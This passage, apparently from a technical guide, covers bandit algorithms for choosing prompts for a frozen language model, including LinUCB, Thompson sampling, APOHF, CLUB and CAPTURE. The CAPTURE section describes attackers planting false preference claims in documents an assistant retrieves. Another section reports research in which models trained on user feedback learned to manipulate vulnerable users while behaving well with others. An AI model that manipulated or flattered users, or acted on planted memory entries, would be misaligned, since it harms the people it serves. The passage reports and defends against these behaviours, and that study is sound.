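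The model also places all the prompts on one scale, which can fail when groups disagree. Suppose a third of users rank the prompts A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. The model's best fit gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025) looks for a Condorcet winner, a prompt that beats every other more than half the time. If there is none, it uses the Copeland score, the number of opponents a prompt beats. In this cycle each prompt beats one opponent, so they still tie.

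### APOHF: choosing which prompts to compare

A pool of 200 prompts has 19,900 possible pairs, far too many to show to users. Lin, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Optimization with Human Feedback*, treat the problem as a dueling bandit, which learns from which of two results was preferred. Their algorithm, APOHF, works in rounds:

1. It turns each prompt into an embedding, and a small neural network predicts a score $h(a)$ from it.
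2. It trains the network from scratch on all the comparisons so far. If $w_i$ is the winner of comparison $i$ and $l_i$ the loser, training minimizes $-\sum_i \log \sigma(h(w_i) - h(l_i))$, plus a penalty on large weights in the network. This raises the winners' scores relative to the losers'.
3. The first prompt, $a_1$, is the one with the highest predicted score.
4. The second prompt is the one with the highest sum of predicted score and uncertainty bonus:

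$$a_2 = \arg\max_a \Big( h(a) + \nu \,\lVert g(a) - g(a_1) \rVert_{V^{-1}} \Big)$$

5. The frozen model answers with each prompt, the user picks an answer, and the result joins the data.

Here $g(a)$ describes how the prediction for prompt $a$ would respond to small changes in the network's weights. The bonus is large when $a$ differs from $a_1$ in ways that earlier comparisons, summarized in the matrix $V$, have not covered. The constant $\nu$ sets how much exploration counts. For example, if A, B and C have predicted scores of 2.0, 1.7 and 1.2, A has the highest score and becomes the first prompt. With $\nu = 1$ and bonuses of 0.2 for B and 0.9 for C, their totals are 1.9 and 2.1, so C becomes the second prompt although its predicted score is the lowest. Without the bonus, A would be compared with itself, and the user's choice would give the network no information.

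Lin and colleagues tested APOHF on 30 tasks with fixed right answers, such as finding antonyms, using 200 prompts for GPT-3.5 and 150 rounds per task. On average, it found better prompts than random search, a linear dueling bandit and double Thompson sampling. On a task that asked for the larger of two animals, the best prompt's accuracy rose from 30% to 55% after 60 rounds and 100% after 120. But on sentiment classification, it was still 0% after 60 rounds and reached 90% by round 120. APOHF also did best at choosing prompts for an image generator and at choosing among finished answers.

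All the "human" choices were simulated. For the 30 tasks, the program used each prompt's accuracy as its true score and drew choices from the Bradley-Terry formula, which guaranteed that they fit the model's assumptions. The choices were also unusually consistent, because the researchers spread the scores so widely that a prompt one standard deviation better than another would win about 99.995% of the time. By comparison, the two human raters in the study by Puech and colleagues agreed on only 69.6% of comparisons. When Lin and colleagues added noise, APOHF's lead shrank and eventually disappeared.

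*Neural Dueling Bandits* (Verma, Dai and colleagues, 2024) proves that regret per round falls towards zero for a rule closely related to APOHF's, but the proof requires a very wide network and a fixed reward function. APOHF's network has just 32 units in each hidden layer, and preferences never changed in its experiments. Like standard RLHF, APOHF weights old and new comparisons equally, so it would probably adapt slowly if preferences changed. A later method, which *PrefPO* (2026) describes as an extension of APOHF, replaces people's choices with a judging model's, which makes comparisons less expensive but reintroduces the judge's biases.

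### When one score hides two groups

Suppose 70% of users prefer prompt A to prompt B every time, and the other 30% prefer B every time. Pooling these choices gives A a lead of 0.85 on the Bradley-Terry scale. The lead would be the same if every user slightly preferred A and chose it 70% of the time. To tell a conflict from a slight shared preference, the operator has to look at repeated choices by the same people or groups.

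Pooled choices also don't measure how strongly people feel. In this example, A gives brief answers, B gives full explanations, and C gives a brief answer followed by a short explanation. The numbers are average satisfaction, from 0 to 1.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group (70%) | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Smaller group (30%) | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Average over users | 0.55 | **0.69** | 0.65 |
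| Worse-off group | 0.20 | 0.60 | **0.65** |

A majority vote picks A, the highest average picks B, and the rule of doing the best for the worst-off group picks C.

Supporters of majority rule value it for treating voters equally. The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, between two options, it is the only rule that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and lets one changed vote break a tie. Majority rule also doesn't require measuring how strongly people feel. But a minority can lose every time, no matter how much it has at stake.

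The argument for averaging users' satisfaction scores is that strong feelings should count for more than weak ones. The economist John Harsanyi argued that someone with an equal chance of being any member of society would choose the arrangement with the highest average welfare. Averaging requires scores that are comparable between people, and it lets users gain influence by exaggerating.

The philosopher John Rawls imagined a similar choice, made by people who don't know their own place in society, but concluded that they would protect themselves in case they ended up in the worst position. He was writing about a society's basic institutions, but the same reasoning can apply to a service people depend on. Critics object that under this rule a tiny gain for a small group can outweigh a large loss for everyone else. Small groups also provide little feedback, so the router may be wrong about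 which group is worst off.

An operator who pools feedback also chooses between these rules, perhaps without noticing, since in this example pooled ratings lead to B and pooled pairwise choices lead to A. If the router can identify a user's group, it can avoid the conflict by using that group's favorite prompt. The conflict remains when the group is unknown or when everyone must see the same answer, as with a public notice.

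### Noise and coordinated manipulation

When feedback shifts, the operator has to decide whether the router should adapt. The shift may be due to chance. Suppose plain answers won 55% of 400 comparisons last month and 62% of 100 this week. The standard error of the difference is about 5.5 percentage points, so a 7-point rise is weak evidence of change. If plain answers still win 62% after 1,000 new comparisons, the standard error falls to 2.9 points and chance is unlikely to explain the rise. An operator who runs this test weekly with a 5% false-alarm rate should still expect two or three false alarms a year.

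Because few users leave ratings, a small campaign can have a large effect. If 120 of 200 genuine ratings are positive, 50 fake negative ones lower the share from 60% to 48%. A good check is to invite a random sample of established users to compare answers, since attackers can't choose who is invited. Coordination alone doesn't prove fraud, because real users may organize to protest a norm they dislike.

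### CAPTURE: a change of mind or a planted preference?

Attackers can also target the information an assistant stores about a single person. Suppose an assistant has recorded that an engineer likes detailed explanations, and then reads that she wants short summaries without code. She may have changed jobs, want brevity only in meetings, or be joking. An attacker may also have planted the sentence in a document the assistant retrieved.

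*CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) proves a limit on rules that judge a claimed preference change only by its source and how recently the old preference was confirmed. For any such rule, the rate of accepting planted claims plus the rate of rejecting genuine ones is at least $1 - \delta$, where $\delta$ measures how well these two clues separate planted claims from genuine ones, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). If a skilled attacker can push $\delta$ down to 0.3, a rule that accepts only 10% of planted claims must reject at least 60% of genuine ones.

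CAPTURE therefore also uses the interaction history. A small language model extracts each possible preference, and a trained gate decides whether to keep the old belief, add a new one, limit it to one context, replace it, quarantine the claim or ask the user. CAPTURE limits these questions to about one in twelve interactions. Accepted claims go into a ledger with separate layers for stable, contextual and passing preferences, with base half-lives of about 69, 7 and 1.4 days. A quarantined claim can't affect answers, and CAPTURE drops it after about 14 days unless something confirms it.

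The main test used 480 simulated histories from 96 synthetic users, with scripted changes of preference:

| Method | Genuine changes followed | Successful attacks | Jokes, typos and the like accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust recent statements | 85.7% | 51.6% | 41.2% |
| Trust only the user's own channel | 74.1% | 20.0% | 19.6% |
| Transformer trained on the same labels | 82.1% | 15.9% | 12.4% |
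| CAPTURE | 83.5% | 11.5% | 8.9% |

Most of the improvement came from training on labelled examples, since a standard network trained on the same labels did nearly as well. CAPTURE was most useful when users pasted in text that an attacker had written. Those attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time against CAPTURE and 43.6% of the time against the rule that trusts the user's channel. But when attackers could use CAPTURE's published weights to refine their wording, their overall success rate rose to 24.7%, compared with 22.1% against the channel rule, a difference that could be due to chance.

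Hossain and colleagues also replayed conversations that 40 people had held with an assistant over two to three weeks. CAPTURE's win rate was 4.5 points higher than that of a memory system that simply replaces old claims with new ones. The conversations were real, but the researchers added the attacks afterwards. CAPTURE updates memories and selects responses, not prompts, so its numbers don't apply to a router. A router could still use CAPTURE's methods of holding back a suspicious update until other evidence supports it and asking the user when the evidence is unclear.

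### Preferences the system has shaped

A system can cause a sincere change in a user's preferences. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. If the assistant soothes her worries about health instead, she may end up eating badly and feeling satisfied. She would then give high ratings, although this outcome would have horrified her at the start.

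In their model, a person's reward function $R_\theta$ depends on a mental state $\theta$, which the system's actions can change. If the system maximizes the sum of each moment's reward, $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}$, it can score higher by manipulating the person. In one example, showing Bob conspiracy theories loses 100 points the first time, because he dislikes them, but turns him into a believer who gives 100 points for each later one. Over three or more steps, converting him gives the highest total. Using Bob's initial preferences throughout, $\sum_t R_{\theta_0}$, avoids this if he starts as a sceptic, but keeps him a believer if he starts as one.

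Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be useful. Their most cautious proposal allows only policies that every reachable version of the person would rate at least as highly as doing nothing. In the Bob example, inaction is the only policy that meets this condition.

A standard contextual bandit maximizes the reward for one request at a time, so it has no incentive to plan to change users' preferences, but it can still change them. Carroll and colleagues point out that clickbait can earn the highest reward at every step while it erodes users' trust. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models on simulated user feedback. The models learned to manipulate vulnerable users even when these made up only 2% of the total, while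 behaving well with everyone else. A router can't invent new tactics, but it could learn which users reward flattery if its pool contains a flattering prompt.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, reply that the cautious criterion would often recommend doing nothing, and that influence on preferences is natural and unavoidable. They propose instead to cap how far a system may move people's preferences from a baseline, both in total and at each step. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) describes another standard, autonomy, under which influence should help people make decisions they would authentically have wanted to make. Both standards allow for a tutor or therapist who changes people for the better. Neither removes the difficulty Carroll and colleagues identified, because someone still has to choose the baseline and the cap, or decide which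 wants are authentic.

An operator can at least measure the router's influence by giving a random group of users one fixed prompt. Suppose that after three months both groups compare the same pairs of answers, and 60% of the router's users choose the flattering answer, compared with 52% of the fixed-prompt group. If the 8-point gap is larger than chance would explain, the router caused it. A shift that appears equally in both groups probably has another cause, though the fixed prompt may influence people too.

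### Who approves a change, and what to record

A user who wants shorter answers should be able to get them without anyone else's approval. For a group's shared tastes, such as plainer wording, the operator can let the router choose among the approved prompts based on the evidence. Norms that affect other people need more care. If users come to prefer answers that mock a minority, the people being mocked may hardly appear in the feedback. A named person responsible for the product should decide such cases after consulting those affected, and someone whose job doesn't depend on usage figures should have to agree. The router can flag the shift but should not approve it, since the router's own choices may have helped cause the shift.

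The ledger in CAPTURE offers a starting point for the record. It stores each claim with its direction, scope, timescale, confidence and source. A router's operator also needs to know how the decision came about:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim and scope | Researchers prefer plainer wording in abstracts |
| Expected duration | Lasting; review in six months |
| Evidence | 62% of 1,000 comparisons, up from 55% of 400; results by group |
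| Source | Random sample of established users; question wording unchanged |
| Router's influence | Same shift among users with a fixed prompt |
| Rule for combining groups | Highest average, with a minimum for each group |
| Decision | Who approved it, who objected and why |
| Way back | Previous prompts and settings |

The operator should also log which prompts the router could have chosen for each request and the probability it gave to each. Otherwise a reviewer can't tell whether users came to prefer a prompt or the router just chose it more often.

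Records about users are sensitive. Hossain and colleagues let users see, correct and delete what CAPTURE stores about them, and their reference version doesn't save claims about protected attributes such as religion. A router operator who also leaves out such claims may be unable to check whether a religious minority is getting worse answers. The operator could collect group membership only in voluntary surveys and store totals instead of individual answers. This would allow some checking with less risk, though very small groups would still be hard to protect and measure.

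## Choosing a prompt for each request

For each request, the router should mostly choose prompts that have done well on similar requests, but it also has to try others to learn how well they work. To do this, LinUCB adds a bonus for uncertainty, Thompson sampling adds randomness where estimates are uncertain, and a learned policy gives every prompt some probability of being chosen.

### Describing the request

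A router uses features of the request and its user, written here as a vector $x$ ($z_t$ in the regret formulas). One feature is usually a constant 1, which lets the router learn how well a prompt does in general. For an assistant that polishes abstracts, the others might record the field, the journal and whether the author is a student.

The simplest features are yes-or-no tags. *No One Size Fits All* (Cho, Watson and colleagues, 2026) used 17, such as whether a question needs specialist knowledge, and had GPT-4o tag each question. Repeated tagging gave the same answer about 99% of the time. Features can also come from past behavior. LinUCB's original paper, *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010), started with more than 1,000 categories describing Yahoo's readers. It reduced them to six numbers, five for how closely a reader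 resembled each of five groups and one constant.

Embeddings take less design work but are much longer. A linear router choosing among 20 prompts has 120 weights to estimate with six features, but 15,360 with a 768-number embedding, far too many for an assistant that gets a few hundred ratings a week. *OLIVIA* (2026), which selects an agent's next action, uses the frozen model's internal state as the feature vector. That requires access to the model's internals, which companies that sell model access over the internet rarely provide.

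### LinUCB step by step

LinUCB assumes that a prompt's average reward is a weighted sum of the features, $x^\top \theta_a$, with separate weights $\theta_a$ for each prompt $a$. To estimate the weights, the router keeps a matrix $A_a$ and a vector $b_a$ for each prompt. The matrix records which features the prompt has met, and the vector records which features came with high rewards. At the start, $A_a = \lambda I$ (the regularization $\lambda$ on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere) and $b_a = 0$. For each request, the router then does the following:

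1. It turns the request into $x$.
2. It estimates each prompt's weights:

$$\hat\theta_a = A_a^{-1} b_a$$

3. It computes a total for each prompt:

$$u_a = x^\top \hat\theta_a + \alpha \sqrt{x^\top A_a^{-1} x}$$

4. It chooses the prompt with the highest total, and the frozen model answers.
5. It observes the reward $r$ and updates the chosen prompt only:

$$A_a \leftarrow A_a + x x^\top, \qquad b_a \leftarrow b_a + r\,x$$

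Step 2 estimates the weights by ridge regression, which fits them to past rewards while penalizing large weights. A larger $\lambda$ strengthens the penalty. In step 3, the first term is the predicted reward. The second is the bonus for uncertainty, which is large when the prompt has rarely been used for requests like this one. The exploration weight $\alpha$ sets how much the bonus counts. APOHF, which chooses pairs of prompts for users to compare, uses a bonus of the same form.

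The bonus depends on the request as well as the prompt. Suppose there are only two features, one marking emails and the other contracts, and a prompt has answered 90 emails and 10 contracts. With $\lambda = 1$, its matrix has 91 and 11 on the diagonal. Before multiplication by $\alpha$, the bonus is $\sqrt{1/91}$, or 0.10, for an email and $\sqrt{1/11}$, or 0.30, for a contract. The router can therefore rely on the prompt's past results for emails while still exploring it for contracts.

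### A worked example

Suppose there is only one type of request, so $x$ is the number 1, and $A$ and $b$ are single numbers. Prompt P has an average reward of 0.70 over 100 uses, and prompt Q has an average reward of 0.65 over 10 uses. With regularization 1, $A$ is the number of uses plus 1, and $b$ is the sum of the rewards.

| | $A$ | $b$ | Estimate $b/A$ | $\sqrt{1/A}$ | Total, $\alpha = 0.3$ | Total, $\alpha = 0.6$ |
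|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 101 | 70 | 0.693 | 0.100 | **0.723** | 0.753 |
| Q | 11 | 6.5 | 0.591 | 0.302 | 0.681 | **0.772** |

With an exploration weight of 0.3, the router chooses P. Above about 0.51 it switches to Q, so at 0.6 it tries Q even though P has the better record. Q's estimate is 0.591 rather than 0.65 because the regularization acts like one extra trial with a reward of zero, which lowers the estimate more after 10 uses than after 100.

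Suppose the router tries Q and the user dislikes the answer, so the reward is 0. Then $A$ becomes 12, Q's total falls to 0.715, and the router uses P for the next request. If the reward had been 1, Q's total would have risen to 0.798 and the router would have used Q again.

Li and colleagues give a formula for $\alpha$ that makes the total a reliable upper limit on the true average reward. For 95% confidence, the formula gives about 2.4, which they warn can be too cautious. They chose $\alpha$ by trying different values on one day's records. Clicks fell when $\alpha$ was too small, because the algorithm missed good articles, and when it was too large, because the algorithm wasted visits on poor ones.

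The main test of LinUCB replayed a week of traffic from Yahoo's front page, about 36 million events, with news articles as the arms. LinUCB earned 12.5% more clicks than a simple bandit that ignored the features. A second version adds weights that all the arms share, so that feedback on one article also informs predictions about others. When the algorithms could learn from only 1% of the data, this version earned 20% more clicks than the simple bandit, while LinUCB with separate weights earned 12% more. With all the data, separate weights did better. A prompt router could also use shared weights, so that feedback on one plain-language prompt informs its estimates for another.

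Li and colleagues note that their approach remains valid when the features change over time, so LinUCB can handle a new mix of requests or users if the features capture the change. Preference drift, however, changes the weights $\theta_a$ rather than the features. With $\alpha = 0.3$, the router in the example keeps using P, and Q's total stays at 0.681 however long Q goes unused. If users come to love Q but still rate P at 0.70, the router will never try Q. One remedy is a forgetting factor, which gives old evidence less weight over time so that the bonus increases again.

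### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling can use the same $A_a$ and $b_a$ but replaces the bonus with a random draw. For each request and each prompt, it draws weights from a normal distribution centered on the estimate:

$$\tilde\theta_a \sim \mathcal N\big(\hat\theta_a,\; v^2 A_a^{-1}\big)$$

It then chooses the prompt with the highest $x^\top \tilde\theta_a$. The constant $v$ has the same role as $\alpha$. A prompt with little feedback has a wide distribution, so its sampled value is sometimes high enough for the prompt to be chosen.

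In the example, P's draws center on 0.693 and Q's on 0.591. With $v = 0.3$, their standard deviations are 0.030 and 0.090, and Q's draw is higher about 14% of the time. With $v = 0.6$, this rises to about 30%. LinUCB would choose the same prompt for the same request until new feedback arrived.

This difference matters when feedback is late. Suppose 100 requests of this type arrive overnight and the ratings come in the next morning. LinUCB with $\alpha = 0.6$ would give Q to all 100 users, while Thompson sampling with $v = 0.6$ would give it to about 30. Chapelle and Li's *An Empirical Evaluation of Thompson Sampling* found Thompson sampling more robust to delayed and batched feedback than the other methods it tested on display advertising and news recommendation.

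*Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoffs* (Agrawal and Goyal, 2012) proves that the regret of Thompson sampling grows no faster than $d^{3/2}\sqrt{T}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $d$ is the number of weights and $T$ the number of requests. The bound on average regret per request therefore halves each time the number of requests quadruples. The proof allows an adversary to choose the features but requires a linear reward with fixed weights, so the guarantee, like LinUCB's, covers shifts in requests but not in preferences.

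### Policies that output probabilities

A learned policy doesn't have to estimate each prompt's reward. A program, often a neural network, gives each prompt a score $h_a(x)$ and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$\pi(a \mid x) = \frac{e^{h_a(x)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{h_{a'}(x)}}$$

The router draws a prompt from these probabilities. After seeing the reward, it changes the network's weights $\phi$ so that the chosen prompt becomes more likely if the reward beat a baseline $c$, such as the recent average, and less likely if it fell short:

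$$\phi \leftarrow \phi + \eta\,(r - c)\,\nabla_\phi \log \pi(a \mid x)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. Suppose two prompts have probabilities of 60% and 40%, and the router draws the second. If the reward is 0.9 and the baseline is 0.65, updating the scores with $\eta = 1$ raises the second prompt's probability to 47%. A reward of 0.4 would lower it to 33%.

Chang, Hogan and colleagues (*Learning to Prompt*, 2026) built a router of this kind for a Dutch tutoring service, with 20 teaching prompts as the arms. They trained it with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. PPO normally plans over several steps, but they treated each conversation as a single step, which makes the problem a contextual bandit.

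A policy can also choose from sets too large for LinUCB, which needs a separate estimate for each option. PURPLE, the method in *Optimizing User Profiles via Contextual Bandits for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Personalization* (Yuan, Du and colleagues, 2026), selects and orders a user's past records for a frozen model's prompt. There are 1.86 million ways to choose and order 5 records out of 20, so PURPLE scores each record and builds the arrangement from the scores. It is easier to train than a live router because it tries 32 arrangements for the same request and compares the results with a known good response.

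*Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (2025) trains a router to select models, using only the reward of the model it chose, as a live router must. The router's features include how much the user cares about quality relative to cost, so one policy can serve users with different priorities. A prompt router could similarly take a stated wish for brevity as a feature. But *Correlation-Aware Contextual Bandits with Surrogate Rewards for LLM Routing* (2026) notes that the feedback in those experiments came from stored benchmark results, not users.

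### Matching the router to the situation

When feedback is scarce, LinUCB or Thompson sampling with a few features is probably the best starting point. Both estimate the uncertainty in their predictions and use each rating efficiently. A policy network usually needs more data, and a few chance ratings early in training can push a good prompt's probability so low that the router rarely tries it again. Training therefore often includes a reward for keeping the probabilities spread out, as it did for the tutoring router.

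Neural networks are better suited to non-linear effects, though a linear router can handle some of them. Suppose a step-by-step prompt scores 0.8 with beginners in mathematics and advanced students in history, but 0.4 with advanced students in mathematics and beginners in history. If all four groups are equally common, a linear router with one feature for level and one for subject predicts 0.6 for everyone. Adding the product of the two features lets the router fit all four scores. When there are too many possible combinations to list, NeuralUCB uses a neural network for the prediction and keeps an uncertainty bonus.

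To estimate from the logs how another router would have done, an operator needs the probability of each choice. LinUCB normally gives its choice a probability of 1 and every other prompt 0, so its logs provide no evidence about the alternatives for that request. With Thompson sampling, the operator can estimate the probabilities by repeating the draw, for example 1,000 times. A policy outputs probabilities directly, but the log must record the ones the system actually used, which can differ. The tutoring router took its favorite prompt 80% of the time and sampled from the policy's probabilities the other 20%. It therefore chose a favorite with a policy probability of 0.5 with probability 0.9, and another prompt with a policy probability of 0.3 with probability 0.06.

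Cho and colleagues ran LinUCB and Thompson sampling on a task similar to prompt selection. The arms were five instructions for rewriting a question, such as simplifying it or adding detail, and GPT-4o answered the rewritten question. Across 16 sets of about 1,050 questions each, Thompson sampling averaged 76.6% accuracy and LinUCB averaged 76.3%, too close to favor either. Average accuracy was 68.1% without rewriting and at most 68.2% with any single fixed instruction.

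However, the comparison with fixed instructions looks unreliable. EXP3, a bandit that ignored the features, scored 75.6% and beat every fixed instruction on all 16 sets. An algorithm that ignores the question should do no better on average than its best single instruction on the same questions, so the bandits and the fixed instructions may have been tested under different conditions. The comparisons between bandits are more informative. Using features raised Thompson sampling's score from 72.2% to 76.6%, but that was only one point above EXP3. The questions had fixed right answers, so the study didn't test changing preferences.

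### Choosing among ready-made responses

A router can also choose a finished response instead of a prompt. MACO, the algorithm in *A Multi-Agent Conversational Bandit Approach to Online Evaluation and Selection*, does this for a user with several devices, such as a phone and a laptop. It assumes that the user's satisfaction with a response is a weighted sum of the numbers in the response's embedding, with one unknown set of weights for the user. It works in phases:

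1. Each device checks which directions in the embedding space its remaining responses cover poorly, and reports them to a central server.
2. The server finds key terms, such as "humorous", that point in those directions, and the device asks the user about them.
3. The device also tries each remaining response an equal number of times and sends summaries of the results to the server.
4. The server combines the summaries from all devices and estimates the user's weights.
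5. Each device drops the responses whose predicted reward is clearly below the best. The margin halves with each phase.

Asking users about key terms is a good idea for prompt routers too, since knowing that someone dislikes humor helps a router judge every prompt meant to produce it. Eliminating responses works poorly when preferences change, because the device can't bring back a response it has dropped.

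One set of tests used 510 combinations of style words, each representing a response in that style. Another used 455 responses that Llama 3 8B wrote to five questions. Each device got 40 or 50 of these at random. MACO's regret was at least 8.29% lower than the best rival's. The difference was much larger on StyleEval, a collection of responses in different styles. With four devices, 1,000 rounds and Google's embeddings, MACO's total regret was 39, compared with 238 for the best rival and 496 for LinUCB.

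The experiments used simulated users with fixed preferences and computed each reward from the similarity between those preferences and a response's embedding, so the rewards fit the algorithm's assumption. MACO also had the advantage of pooling data across devices, while the competing algorithms ran separately on each one. It's unclear how much the pooling helped. In theory, MACO's total regret should grow roughly with the square root of the number of devices, so going from 4 to 16 should double it. On StyleEval it almost quadrupled, from 39 to 153, so regret per device hardly fell.

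Ready-made responses have advantages over prompts. People can review them before any user sees them, the system doesn't have to generate anything, and each option the router chooses from is a fixed text. A prompt produces a different text for each request, and often a different one when the same request is repeated, so the rewards are noisier. But a prompt also works for requests nobody has foreseen, whereas the 455 responses covered only five questions. Ready-made responses suit a help desk that gets the same questions every day, but they can't be used for tasks such as polishing a new abstract.

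### Features that miss what matters

A router can't treat two requests differently if their features are the same. In the earlier example, one prompt was better on emails and the other on contracts, and choosing the better prompt for each request would raise the average reward from 0.70 to 0.90. Without a feature that separates emails from contracts, the router can't make those choices, even with more feedback.

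Long feature vectors can also have this fault. The tutoring router first described each topic with a standard embedding, but the embeddings for different school subjects were nearly the same, with cosine similarities above 0.92 (1 means the same direction). Chang and colleagues added a separate code of 64 numbers for each subject, which the router learned during training. These codes had similarities between −0.33 and 0.24, so the router could tell the subjects apart.

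An embedding can also capture the wrong kind of similarity. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a user who wants relaxing films for Friday night. A similarity search favors a past request that mentions Friday night but asks for suspense. A prompt router could make the same mistake with "revise this abstract", which looks the same whether it comes from a nervous student or a professor in a hurry.

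To find features the router is missing, the operator can break down each prompt's rewards by something the system records but the router doesn't use, such as document type. If the best prompt differs by document type, the router needs that feature.

### Collapse onto one prompt

Sometimes a router gives nearly everyone the same prompt. That is fine if the prompt is best for everyone, so the operator has to check whether the router is failing to use useful information. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026) shows how to check this with a router that chose among models rather than prompts. The smallest model was the right choice for 79.3% of the 3,000 test requests, and the router picked it almost every time, so it was right equally often. Its accuracy was practically the same whether it used all 13 features, only those describing length, or only the others.

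The router's collapse hurt performance more on some kinds of requests than on others. On a test set like the training data, the collapsed router's answers scored 78.7%, against 86.6% for the best possible routing. On medical exam questions, they scored 39.2%, against about 83% for the best possible routing. Testing only on familiar requests would have made the problem look minor.

When a bandit router collapses, it has often learned only what works on average. In 13 of 15 runs by Cho and colleagues, the bandits without features settled on one instruction per question set. Common requests can also dominate the learning. Chang and colleagues balanced the subjects in their training data, but the router still favoured prompts that worked for the most common subjects. Subjects such as economics and physics provided too little live data to correct this.

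The operator can test whether the router is ignoring the request by comparing it with a rule that always uses the router's most frequent prompt, and by shuffling the features among stored requests to see whether the choices change. If neither makes a difference, the router is ignoring the request. Giving every prompt a small minimum probability lets the operator keep collecting some evidence about each one, but there should be a limit on how much exploration users are exposed to.

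### Starting without prior data

A new router has no data, so its first users get nearly random prompts. Once the pool is established, the router may never try a newly added prompt. In the worked example, a prompt with no record has $A = 1$ and $b = 0$, so its total equals the exploration weight $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.6$, that total is well below P's 0.753. The router would try the new prompt only if $\alpha$ exceeded 0.77.

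A warm start gives the router estimates from earlier data. *OrcaRouter* (2026), a model router based on LinUCB, uses a set of practice requests for which it knows every option's reward. For a prompt router, this would mean answering each practice request with every prompt and scoring all the answers, so 300 requests and 20 prompts would need 6,000 answers. If $X$ lists the features of the practice requests and $r_a$ the rewards of option $a$, the starting weights are

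$$\hat\theta_a = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top r_a$$

*OrcaRouter* can then either keep learning or stay fixed. The fixed mode would make little sense for changing preferences.

Old data can also make the router too confident. *ParetoBandit* (2026), another model router, therefore reduces the old data's weight. The operator chooses $n_{\text{eff}}$, the number of real observations the old data should count as, and the system multiplies the old $A$ and $b$ by $n_{\text{eff}}$ divided by the number of old observations. It then adds regularization without changing the estimates.

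Suppose a judging model has scored 1,000 of a prompt's answers at 0.60 on average, but real users would rate them 0.80 on average. If the model's scores count in full, the estimate after 20 user ratings is 0.604. If they count as only 20 observations, the estimate is 0.70. With $\alpha = 0.6$, the smaller count also raises the starting bonus from 0.02 to 0.13, which makes the prompt more likely to be chosen and receive those 20 ratings.

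In Li and colleagues' experiments, warm starts helped the algorithms match articles to readers, but performance was less stable than when the algorithms learned the weights from live clicks. Upper-confidence methods had particular trouble correcting a biased start because their bonus accounts for scarce data but not for misleading data. Chang and colleagues trained their live router on simulated students for only 2,000 steps, compared with 16,000 in their simulation study, to keep it from fitting the simulation too closely. Feedback from real students later changed which prompt the router favored.

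### Switching prompts in mid-conversation

The router can choose a prompt once per conversation or for each message. Choosing for each message lets it switch prompts when a user is unhappy. *Online Multi-LLM Selection via Contextual Bandits under Unstructured Context Evolution* (Poon, Dai and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to choosing models instead of prompts. At each step, LinUCB picks a model based on the conversation so far, then updates its estimates based on whether the user is satisfied. If the user isn't satisfied, the next model receives the earlier attempts as input, which often improves its answer.

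Poon and colleagues measure "myopic" regret, which compares each choice with the best one for the conversation as it stands. This avoids predicting how the conversation will develop, but it ignores any effect on later messages. For example, a tutor's full solution that gets a high rating at once would count as a success, even if it leaves the student with nothing to work out.

When the operator switches prompts during a conversation, the earlier answers still show the old prompt's style, and the frozen model tends to imitate them. Switching models causes the same problem to a lesser extent. The new prompt may look worse than it is, or better because of what the old one did. To check, the operator can compare a prompt's average reward when it starts a conversation with its average when it replaces another prompt. If these are 0.75 and 0.65 on similar requests, switching probably lowers the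 reward, though part of the gap may be due to users who were already unhappy before the switch.

Chang and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping one prompt for the whole conversation. This slows learning, because each conversation yields one reward instead of one per message, and a student who gets an unsuitable prompt keeps it until the conversation ends. A compromise is to switch when the user asks, or when the predicted gain is larger than the measured loss from switching. The router's features should then include the previous prompt and the number of messages so far, so that it can learn which changes work.

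## Sharing feedback between groups without spreading unsafe choices

A router that learns about each group of users separately has very little evidence about the small groups. If a group has 40 ratings, adding 460 from people with the same taste cuts the standard error of the router's estimate for that group by about 70%, because the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of ratings.

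Borrowed feedback can also mislead. People recovering from an eating disorder and adults who train at a gym may both give high ratings to a prompt that asks the model for exact calorie targets. A router that pools these ratings will use the gym-goers' approval as a reason to choose the prompt for people in recovery, whom it could harm, and more ratings will increase its confidence in that choice.

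### CLUB: pooling until the evidence says otherwise

"Clustering of bandits" algorithms sort users into groups while learning what they like. *Online Clustering of Bandits* (Gentile, Li and Zappella, 2014) introduced the first, CLUB. CLUB describes each option by a list of features $x$ and gives each user $i$ a list of weights $w_i$, so the predicted reward is $x^\top w_i$. For prompts, the features might be formality and length, and the weights would show how much a user likes each. CLUB treats users as points in a graph, where a link between two users means there is not yet good evidence that they differ. The points could also be contexts, such as a kind of request from a kind of user, which a prompt router would usually need.

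1. CLUB starts by linking every user to every other.
2. When user $i$ makes a request, it finds the user's cluster: everyone it can reach from $i$ by following links.
3. It adds up the records of everyone in the cluster and estimates one set of weights, as if they were a single person.
4. It picks an option by LinUCB's rule, using the pooled records.
5. It observes the reward and updates the records of user $i$ only.
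6. It compares $i$'s own weights with those of each linked user $j$, and cuts the link if they differ by more than their combined uncertainty:

$$\lVert w_i - w_j \rVert > c_i + c_j, \qquad c_i = \alpha_2 \sqrt{\frac{1+\log(1+T_i)}{1+T_i}}$$

$T_i$ is the number of requests from user $i$ so far, and a smaller $\alpha_2$ makes CLUB cut links sooner. Suppose two users' estimated weights are 0.5 apart and $\alpha_2 = 1$. After 10 requests each, the combined uncertainty is 1.11, so CLUB keeps the link. After 100 requests each, it is 0.47, which is less than 0.5, so CLUB cuts the link.

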